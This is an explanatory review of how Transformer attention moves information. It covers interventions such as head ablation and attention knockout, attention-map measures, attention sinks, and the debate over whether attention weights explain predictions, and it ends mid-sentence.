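# Removing and redirecting attention to test which Transformer layers integrate context

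## How attention moves information, and what integrating context globally means

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It is now the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately.

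Attention is the only part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens, so researchers can interfere with it and observe what changes. They switch off parts of it, block attention from one token to another, or shift attention from some tokens to others. One aim is to find which layers combine information from the whole text, or "integrate context globally". That phrase covers several claims that need different evidence, and telling them apart requires understanding how attention moves information.

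### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds to that vector. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h^{l}(i) + \text{MLP}^{l}(i)$$

The middle term sums over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own attention and output (the original Transformer had eight per layer). The last term comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later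 layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

This persistence makes it harder to determine what a single layer does. The output of layer 20 may depend on a sentence from the first page because layer 3 retrieved information from it, even if layer 20 retrieved none.

The MLP applies the same function to each token separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the MLP's contribution a local update and attention's a global one. Without attention, the model can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues analyze this case using a model with no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLPs would not give it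 access to earlier tokens.

Every attention sublayer is global in Geva and colleagues' sense, because its design lets it draw on every token the attention mask allows. This follows from the architecture and needs no experiment, so the interesting claims are about how a trained layer uses that access.

### One head's output

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To work out what token $i$ receives, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$, which gives a score for each pair. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights $a_{ij}$, all of them positive, and for each attending token they sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

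$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i = x_iW_Q$, $k_j = x_jW_K$ and $v_j = x_jW_V$, where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ turns the result back into a vector of full length. (The formula leaves out bias terms and the normalisation that models apply to each token's vector.)

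The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A language model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. BERT, an older model that processes a whole passage at once, has no such mask, so its sums run over all tokens.

This output depends on both the attention weights, which determine where a head reads, and the value vectors, which determine what it reads there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, because they depend on different matrices and because two later tokens that give the same weight to an earlier token receive the same thing from it. A map of attention weights therefore shows only where the head reads.

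The omission can matter a lot. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice the length that a weight of 1 adds with a value vector of length 1. The same paper reports that in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high attention.

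Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the effect in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the length of the weighted vector that each token adds to the head's output, rather than the weight alone. Earlier work had found that the separator token BERT uses between passages receives very large weights. It nevertheless adds little to the output, because its vectors before weighting tend to be shorter where its weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and the length of the vector before weighting was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Across all tokens, these lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average. Weights are therefore a tolerable first estimate of how much an ordinary word contributes, but a bad one for separators and similar tokens.

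The sum-to-one rule probably helps explain this, because it forces a head to put its full attention somewhere. Elhage and colleagues note that when no token matches, heads often attend to a default position with a small value vector. Such tokens, known as attention sinks, can dominate an attention map while adding almost nothing to the computation.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and neither the weights nor the lengths would show this.

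### Relays

A token can also receive information from another token it never attends to. Geva and colleagues use the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a good model completes with "Apple". In a simplified version with only the tokens "Beats", "Music" and "by", suppose "Music" gives half of its attention to "Beats" in layer 1. The residual stream at "Music" then carries information about both words. If "by" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Music" and none to "Beats" in layer 2, it still receives information about "Beats" through "Music".

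For two heads in sequence, Elhage and colleagues multiply the two tables of attention weights to get the combined attention. The route from "Beats" to "by" then has weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, although the direct weight is zero in both layers. A popular method for whole models also accounts for what each token keeps of its own vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates it with three tokens. The method averages each table with one in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. In the present example, the averaging halves both weights, so the route's weight becomes 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The halving is a convention, and the method still ignores the value vectors, so neither number measures how much information about "Beats" reaches "by". Both do show that two tokens can be connected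 even when the attention map has a zero between them.

Relays are common, and *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) bases its argument against raw attention weights on them. The streams mix more with each layer, so a late layer's attention weight on the token "Music" applies to whatever information has collected at that position by then.

Geva and colleagues found evidence that information about a subject collects at the last token of its name. They converted the residual stream at several positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a somewhat larger open model, into rankings of vocabulary items, and counted how many of the top 50 also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the other positions they checked. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026)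 treats this gathering of information as part of the standard picture of how models recall facts. However, Geva and colleagues trace most of the added material to the MLP sublayers at that position, so a later head that reads from it gets facts supplied by the model's parameters as well as information that attention brought from earlier tokens.

The words after the subject can also relay information about it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an experiment that stopped all but the last of the relation tokens (the "is owned by" part) from attending to the subject. This markedly changed what later heads drew from those tokens, which means that the tokens normally contain subject information by then.

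When information passes between tokens in several steps, each step needs a separate layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a head in layer 3 can read only what earlier tokens' streams contain at that same depth. If layer 10 adds a fact to the stream of the token "Music", no head in layer 5 can read it, no matter how far back that head can attend.

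Relays can also affect where a later head reads, through the keys. Elhage and colleagues found this in small models with two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the token that follows it. A head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, uses this information to find where the current token occurred before. It then attends to the token that came next and raises the predicted probability that the same token will follow again. The induction head could not find the right place without the first-layer head, even though its attention map looks self-explanatory.

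### Reach, necessity and combination

The claim that a layer integrates context globally may be about distance, importance, or a particular kind of computation.

A layer's reach is the distance, in tokens, from which it brings in information. Vaswani and colleagues designed attention so that any two positions are one step apart. If each token could attend only to a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens, information would need on the order of $n/r$ layers to cross a text of $n$ tokens. Full attention therefore permits unlimited reach within the context, but a layer may use only part of it. To test how much it uses, a researcher can change the vector of a distant token, hold the rest of the layer's input fixed, and check whether the layer's output changes. Large attention weights on distant tokens are weaker evidence, since the value vectors of those tokens may be tiny. Information can also be relayed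 between tokens, so a head that reads only its left-hand neighbour may pick up something that began a thousand tokens earlier. Any statement about reach therefore has to specify whether it measures the distance to the token being read or to the origin of the information.

A layer's or head's access to context is necessary for a task if removing it makes the output worse. The evidence is a drop in the probability of the correct answer, or a rise in prediction error, that is larger than an equally large disturbance elsewhere would cause. Necessity depends on the task. Prompts like the "Beats Music" example depend on one name and one relation, and a layer that is necessary for them may be unused on other kinds of text.

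An attention head may contribute to the output even if removing it has no visible effect, because another head may bring in the same information, or later components may make up for the loss within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list this among the main weaknesses of such experiments. They also warn that crude replacements, such as zeros or noise, can cause the opposite error by pushing the model into internal states that never occur in normal use, where the output may suffer for reasons unrelated to the head's job.

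Combination is the most demanding claim. It holds if a layer joins several pieces of context into something that none of them gives alone. Suppose two earlier tokens each carry a bit, $a$ and $b$, and the final token needs to know whether exactly one of them is 1. A head can bring both bits over, but all it delivers is a sum, $s = a + b$. An MLP can then compute $s - 2\max(0, s-1)$, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Blocking either token can change the result, but it can change the plain sum too, so blocking does not distinguish a layer that combines from a layer that adds. What does distinguish them is varying both tokens and checking whether the effect of one depends on the other:

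$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For the plain sum this comes to 0. For the exactly-one rule it is −2.

Elhage and colleagues studied models that have attention but no MLPs. They imagined recording all the attention weights in one run, then holding them fixed in a second. With the weights fixed, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens. Anything beyond addition in such a model has to come from tokens influencing each other's attention weights, and a single head can do this only crudely. If one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head multiplies how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep" by how strongly "keep" promotes "mind" or "bay", so it cannot pair "in" only with "mind".

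In most models, a layer's MLP works on what the same layer's attention has just brought in. Geva and colleagues note that in GPT-J the two run in parallel, so the MLP's input is the residual stream from before that layer's attention. In such a model, one layer's attention can bring in two pieces of context while the MLP that combines them is in a later layer. Which of the two layers integrated the context is then partly a matter of definition.

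A head or layer can have some of the three properties without the others. A head that copies one name from 5,000 tokens back has great reach and may be necessary for predicting the next word, but it combines nothing. A layer in which "good" reads the "not" just before it may compute a reversed meaning, which combines information across only one token. A head that averages over the entire context has full reach, but if three other heads do much the same, it isn't necessary unless they are removed too.

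### The interventions, and one head worked through

The experiments interfere with the model in a handful of ways:

- Head ablation replaces a head's output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the output that the head produced on another input.
- Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen tokens to chosen tokens in chosen layers, by setting their scores to minus infinity as the causal mask does.
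- Attention redistribution changes how a head shares its attention among tokens while the head stays active.
- Disturbing earlier tokens means altering their vectors at some layer and measuring the damage to later tokens.
- Skipping a layer passes the residual stream on to the next layer with nothing added.

Knockout usually blocks attention in several neighbouring layers at once. Geva and colleagues used a sliding window of layers, and *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the same window to prompts in English and other languages. Any effect comes from blocking the whole window, so attributing it to the middle layer requires further argument.

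A small example shows how interventions on a single head differ in their effects. If a head gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0.1, 4 and −2, its output is 0.07 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.67.

| Intervention | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Zero ablation of the head | none | 0 |
| Knockout of the second token | 0.875, 0, 0.125 | −0.16 |
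| Knockout of the first token | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Half of the first token's weight moved to the others in proportion | 0.35, 0.43, 0.22 | 1.34 |
| Uniform weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.70 |

The first token receives 70 percent of the attention but contributes 0.07 of the output. If it were a thousand tokens back and the other two were nearby, the head would look long-range on an attention map, even though nearly all of its output would come from the nearby tokens.

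Zero ablation removes 0.67 but doesn't show which token it came from. Knocking out the second token turns the output negative, mostly because the token's own contribution of 0.80 is lost. The small remaining change occurs because the softmax shares the full weight between the other two tokens, increasing each one's weight by a quarter.

Knocking out the first token changes the output by 1.33, more than knocking out the second token does (0.83), although the first token supplied almost nothing. Its large weight kept the other two weights small, and they more than triple when it is removed. A large effect from blocking a token therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the information in that token. Moving half of the weight away from the first token changes the output in the same direction, doubling it.

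Uniform weights are very different from the original ones but give nearly the same output, 0.70 against 0.67. This agreement is a coincidence of the three values, so it does not show that the head's weights don't matter. If the second value were −4 instead of 4, the original weights would give −0.93 and uniform weights about −1.97. This bears on whether weights can serve as a faithful explanation, one that matches the computation that produced the output. Real value vectors have many coordinates, 64 per head in the original Transformer, and two different sets of weights will seldom give the same result on all of them. For the model's output to stay the same, the results need to match only in what later layers use.

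## What attention maps show layer by layer

Researchers can study where a layer gets its information by running the model normally and recording its attention weights, which takes less computation than other methods. The weights for one head form a table with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. Researchers usually draw this table as a heat map. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 maps for every text, so researchers reduce each map to one or two numbers.

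### Attention distance and attention entropy

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used two such numbers. The mean attention distance is the average number of tokens between the attending token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

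The outer sum runs over the texts $x$. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally, so with natural logarithms $e^{H}$ is an effective number of tokens.

Two heads can have the same mean attention distance but different entropies. Suppose a token can attend to itself and to the 100 tokens before it. A head that splits its attention equally between the token itself and the farthest token has a mean distance of 50, although it gives no attention to the token 50 positions back. A head that attends evenly to all 101 tokens also has a mean distance of 50. The first head's entropy is 0.69, and the second's is 4.62.

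Vig and Belinkov measured how far attention reaches in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with an average length of about 28 tokens. Mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. It was somewhat higher in layers 0 and 1, where many heads spread their attention over all preceding tokens. Heads in the same layer differed widely. Distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61, but one head in layer 5 had the longest mean distance in the model (14.2 tokens) and one of the lowest entropies (0.41, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over fewer than two tokens). It attended to single words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart.

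BERT has a similar mixture. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded its attention maps on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention so broadly that no word got more than about 10 percent, so their output is roughly an average of the sentence. In the last layer, attention from the special token that BERT uses to classify the whole input had an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens.

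The best-known claim about local and global layers comes from work on Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) measured attention distance across the image and found that it increases with depth, although some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged the distances over 5,000 images. They found both local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the highest. When they trained the larger models on ImageNet alone, without a much larger dataset, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally and the models performed much worse.

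The progression from local to global attention also depends on the training objective, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared vision Transformers trained in six ways. Those that learned from labels or by contrasting images had only global heads in their last layers, while those that learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image had a mix of local and global heads there.

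Entropy profiles are even less consistent. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that, in three open language models across 11 tasks, entropy falls sharply in the shallow layers, rises and declines in the middle, then rises again before a final decline. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found a different pattern in each of three models. Entropy fell steadily from 3.91 to 0.79 in OPT-1.3B, followed a W shape in LLaMA-1B and oscillated in GPT-2. The paper interprets the broad attention in LLaMA-1B's middle layers as context integration, but entropy alone can't show this, because a head that spreads its attention over 20 neighbouring tokens can have the same entropy as one that spreads it over 20 distant tokens. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), whether one group of tokens appeared to attend farther than another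 depended on the definition of entropy, so the paper advises against treating entropy as a measure of distance.

### Local maps and global contents

Even a correct attention distance describes only the position that a head reads. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) investigated where the information at that position originally came from.

They ran BERT, without any fine-tuning, on 1,800 examples from a dataset of sentence pairs. They used only examples of up to 64 tokens, because each BERT head has 64 output dimensions and on longer inputs different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. For each head they computed how sensitive its output at token $i$ is to a small change in the vector of token $j$, as a share of the total:

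$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert \partial\,\text{head}(i)/\partial x_j\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial\,\text{head}(i)/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

They calculated the shares in two ways. When $x_j$ are the vectors entering the head's own layer, the shares measure what the head does locally. When $x_j$ are the word vectors at the bottom of the model, the shares trace the output back through every earlier layer, including the MLPs.

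The local shares matched the attention maps closely, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90 percent of heads. Much of this agreement follows from how the shares are calculated, though Pascual and colleagues take it as validation of the method. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to $x_j$ is $a_{ij}$ times the same matrices for every token, so the shares equal the attention weights whatever the value vectors contain. The method therefore measures how much a token could change the output, which may differ from how much it adds to the output.

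Pascual and colleagues then plotted both measures by relative position, showing layers 2, 5 and 10 as examples. In the attention maps, heads in layer 2 attend mainly to preceding tokens, and three of them give almost no weight to following tokens. This reverses with depth, and in the later layers most heads attend more to following tokens. The German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same reversal. Most of this asymmetry disappeared when the researchers traced the outputs back to the input words. The contributions were much more uniform across positions than the attention weights, especially after layer 4. The correlation between a head's attention map and its input contributions was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median correlation was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

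The mismatch arises because tokens can relay information from other tokens. Suppose the early layers have moved information from tokens 1 to 29 into token 30. A head in layer 10 that attends from token 20 only to token 30 then receives information from both sides of token 20, although its attention map shows only a link to a token ten positions ahead. Pascual and colleagues explain the uniform pattern by proposing that the early layers collect preceding context, which later heads also pick up when they attend to following tokens.

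One pattern remained after the tracing in the first four layers, where heads that attend only within their own sentence of the pair also have input shares that stay within that sentence. If the tokens had already absorbed words from the other sentence, the shares would have included those words. The pattern disappears after layer 4. This is better evidence about layers than the uniform averages because it places the start of mixing between sentences about a third of the way up BERT's 12 layers.

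The averages don't show that layer 10 gathers information from other tokens. A layer-10 head that attended only to its own token would still have near-uniform input shares if that token had already collected information from the whole text. The near-uniform shares are also averages over many examples, and in individual examples nearby tokens still tended to contribute most. The context was at most 64 tokens long.

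Raghu and colleagues used gradients in a similar way on vision Transformers. They found that the region of the image that influences a patch became much more global about halfway through the network, even though some heads in the lowest layers attend across the whole image. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) tested video Transformers by keeping only the half of the heads with the shortest attention distances, or only the half with the longest, then altering one token and measuring how distant tokens responded. In the early layers, the long-distance heads produced the stronger response. Over the full depth, however, the short-distance heads could produce a stronger one, because information travelled through several of them in turn. Ranking heads by attention distance can therefore give the wrong order for how well they connect distant tokens.

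### Attention sinks

Much of the attention in a typical map goes to tokens with little content. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token of each sentence from their distance calculations. That attention made up 57 percent of the total in GPT-2 small, and more than 97 percent in some heads. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

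The sum-to-one rule helps explain this: a head that finds nothing relevant can avoid affecting the residual stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows what this does to the output. If the first token's value vector is approximately zero,

$$\text{head}(i)\approx(1-a_{i1})\sum_{j>1}\tilde a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

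where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The sink works as a volume control. With 97 percent of its attention on the sink, a head delivers 3 percent of what it would deliver otherwise.

Clark and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about BERT's separators. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, changing that attention slightly has very little effect on the model's training loss. They also doubted that separators collect information about the passage for other heads to use, because more than 90 percent of the separators' own attention goes to themselves and each other. Pascual and colleagues disagree. In their attributions, separators contain general context, so they argue that heads attending to separators gather that context. But they measure shares, which can be spread evenly over a whole text even when the head's output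 is tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators have short weighted vectors supports Clark and colleagues' account.

Changing the sum-to-one rule tests the explanation more directly. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained otherwise similar models with different attention functions and measured the share of heads that gave the first token a large average weight. The share was 18.18 percent with softmax. With a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, it was 0.44 percent when the weights could sum to any value and 30.24 percent when they had to sum to 1. Prediction error was nearly the same for all three (3.73, 3.70 and 3.74).

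Attention sinks can form in more than one way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes one in which a few entries of a token's residual stream grow into the thousands. The normalisation before each attention sublayer then shrinks all the other entries, leaving almost the same vector whatever the token was. Many queries can match the key computed from that vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks in every model.

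Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Attention averages tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. In a simplified Transformer with no residual stream and no nonlinear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

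$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar a^{L}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar a^{1}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and $\bar a$ is the sum of the attention weights of all heads plus a term for the token's own stream. Attention that goes to a sink reduces the weight on every other path, which lowers the bound. More layers and longer texts add paths, so the authors expect stronger sinks in large models and models trained on long contexts.

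Their measurements support this. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token at least 0.8 of their attention rose from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. They also changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and found that the change spread much further to other tokens when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

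When Barbero and colleagues removed that token from the input of a small model that had always had it in training, the sink vanished, but prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Removing the token badly disrupted the model, and similar disruption may partly explain the wider spread of attention in Gemma.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, changed only the training loss. They trained small eight-layer models to find the value that belongs to a given key in a 96-token sequence of mostly filler. The models gave 31.6 percent of their attention to the first token when the loss covered every position, and 4.9 percent when it covered only the answer. Recall was essentially unchanged, at 32.0 and 33.3 percent respectively. Their explanation is that a loss at every position forces heads to produce output even where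 there is nothing worth reading.

Rizwan and colleagues compare these figures with an even split of about 1 percent, but that percentage applies only to the last token. Earlier tokens have fewer tokens to attend to, so a head that always attended evenly would average about 4.4 percent over 96 tokens. Compared with that average, training on the answer alone left almost no sink.

Over-mixing alone does not easily explain the result, since depth and context length were the same in both cases. The result is also somewhat at odds with Barbero and colleagues' finding that short contexts produce almost no sinks, although the models and data were very different. The experiment was small, with models of about a million parameters, and the three training runs with the full loss gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Guessing any value present in the sequence would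 score 25 percent, so neither version had learned much retrieval. The unchanged recall is therefore weak evidence that sinks don't help with retrieval.

### What a map can establish

Sinks make it easy to mistake an idle head for a long-range one. If token 500 gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to its left-hand neighbour, the mean distance is about 449 tokens. But if the first token's value vector is near zero, almost all of the head's output comes from the neighbour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, LLaMA-1B's attention to tokens 100 positions back appeared more than three times as strong as its attention to tokens five back, because in that sample the token 100 positions back was the first token of the text.

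Entropy has the same problem. A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink has near-zero entropy, so unless a study leaves the sink out, falling entropy in the deep layers may mean that more heads are idle. Multiplying the maps of all layers to account for relays doesn't help either. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the product puts nearly all attention on a few unimportant tokens, whatever the text. When they separated the paths by number of attention steps, the sinks were weakest in single-step paths. They suggest that models may gather context in fewer effective steps than they have layers.

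If we exclude sinks and account for value vectors, an attention map can show that a head read from a distant position and could have added something from there to the residual stream. If a head gives almost no weight to tokens more than 20 positions back, and their value vectors are of ordinary length, then it brought in almost nothing directly from that far away, though information from those tokens may still have arrived through relays.

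An attention map can't show whether a head is necessary, because it records a single run and not what the output would have been without that head. Researchers even dispute whether attention weights explain the output of the run they come from. It is harder still to tell from a map whether a layer combines the information its attention gathers, because this often happens in the MLP, after the attention step that the map records.

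## Whether attention weights describe the computation

Researchers often use attention weights to explain a model's output. If a classifier labels a film review negative and gives most of its attention to "waste", a heat map of the weights suggests that this word caused the label. In 2019 and 2020, several groups debated whether that inference is valid. Their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design, so the numerical results do not transfer to Transformers, but one explanation that came out of the debate does.

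### Different weights, same prediction

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information from one word to the next. The disputed classifiers used a recurrent encoder, usually an LSTM, that read the text in both directions and produced a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention step gave each word a weight $a_t$, and a final layer turned the weighted average of the vectors into a prediction. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, and only the final layer came after the attention step.

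Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

They compared the weights with two other measures: the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word when the attention weights are held fixed, and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it averaged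 0.13 for one class and 0.08 for the other, close to the 0 expected by chance.

The agreement was much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple layer that processes each word separately. τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, and to 0.81 on hospital notes about anemia. They suspected that the recurrent encoder had weakened the agreement, because it lets every $h_t$ contain information from every other word.

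For the second property, they kept the encoder's vectors and changed only the weights. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set highlighted "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the difference came close to that maximum.

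The formula for a two-class model makes this less surprising. If $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t a_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t s_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

The weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the scores $s_t$. If the encoder has spread the evidence over four words, so that their scores are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, any weights give a prediction between 0.87 and 0.89. If one word scores 8 and the others 0, the prediction can be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the weights.

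The exceptions in the data fit this account. When a model checking hospital notes for diabetes answered yes, changing the attention weights did change its prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words in such notes that almost settle the diagnosis.

### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention step by importance, whatever words those vectors came from. Their classifiers assigned questions to ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some classifiers attended to individual words, and others to words within each sentence and then to the sentences. To erase a vector, they set its weight in the last attention step to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1.

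Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. This is some evidence that attention weights describe the computation, but the effects were small. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often changed the output by almost the same amount. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 80 percent of documents, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

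They then erased items from the highest attention weight down until the decision changed, and compared this with erasing in random order and in order of the gradient. A good ranking should need few erasures. Attention usually needed fewer than the random order, but in every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the other way round. In recurrent models that attend to hundreds of words, a large share of the words often had to be erased before the decision changed, so in those cases the few words with high weights were not the reason for the decision.

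Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder let each word take in information only from its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, the attention ranking was generally about as good as the gradient ranking or better. Two independent studies thus found that attention weights track importance reasonably well when each vector still represents a single word, but poorly once an encoder has mixed the vectors.

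Rescaling after erasure increases every remaining weight, so part of the effect may come from the other items, as in the earlier three-token example. Serrano and Smith rescaled because the average vector would otherwise shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. In a working model, trained parameters compute the weights from the encoder's vectors. Jain and Wallace had cut that connection and chosen new weights freely for each text. Because an average IMDb review has 179 words and the new weights had to match only one number, they were bound to find weights that worked. This did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first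 one false.

They ran four tests of their own, all with LSTMs on two-class tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with uniform attention to test whether the tasks needed attention. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They dropped the first two datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts.

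They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film-review sentences, the weights were similar from model to model. On diabetes notes without the diagnosis, the weights already differed quite a bit between these models, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

The third test used a simple network that processes each word in isolation and had to average the words using weights taken from elsewhere. Arbitrary weights should be useless to this network, but the LSTM's weights helped on all four remaining datasets. On IMDb, F1 was 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights the simple network learned itself, and 0.905 with the LSTM's.

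The fourth test corrected the flaw they had criticised. They trained an entire second model, an adversary, to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. Its loss for each text was

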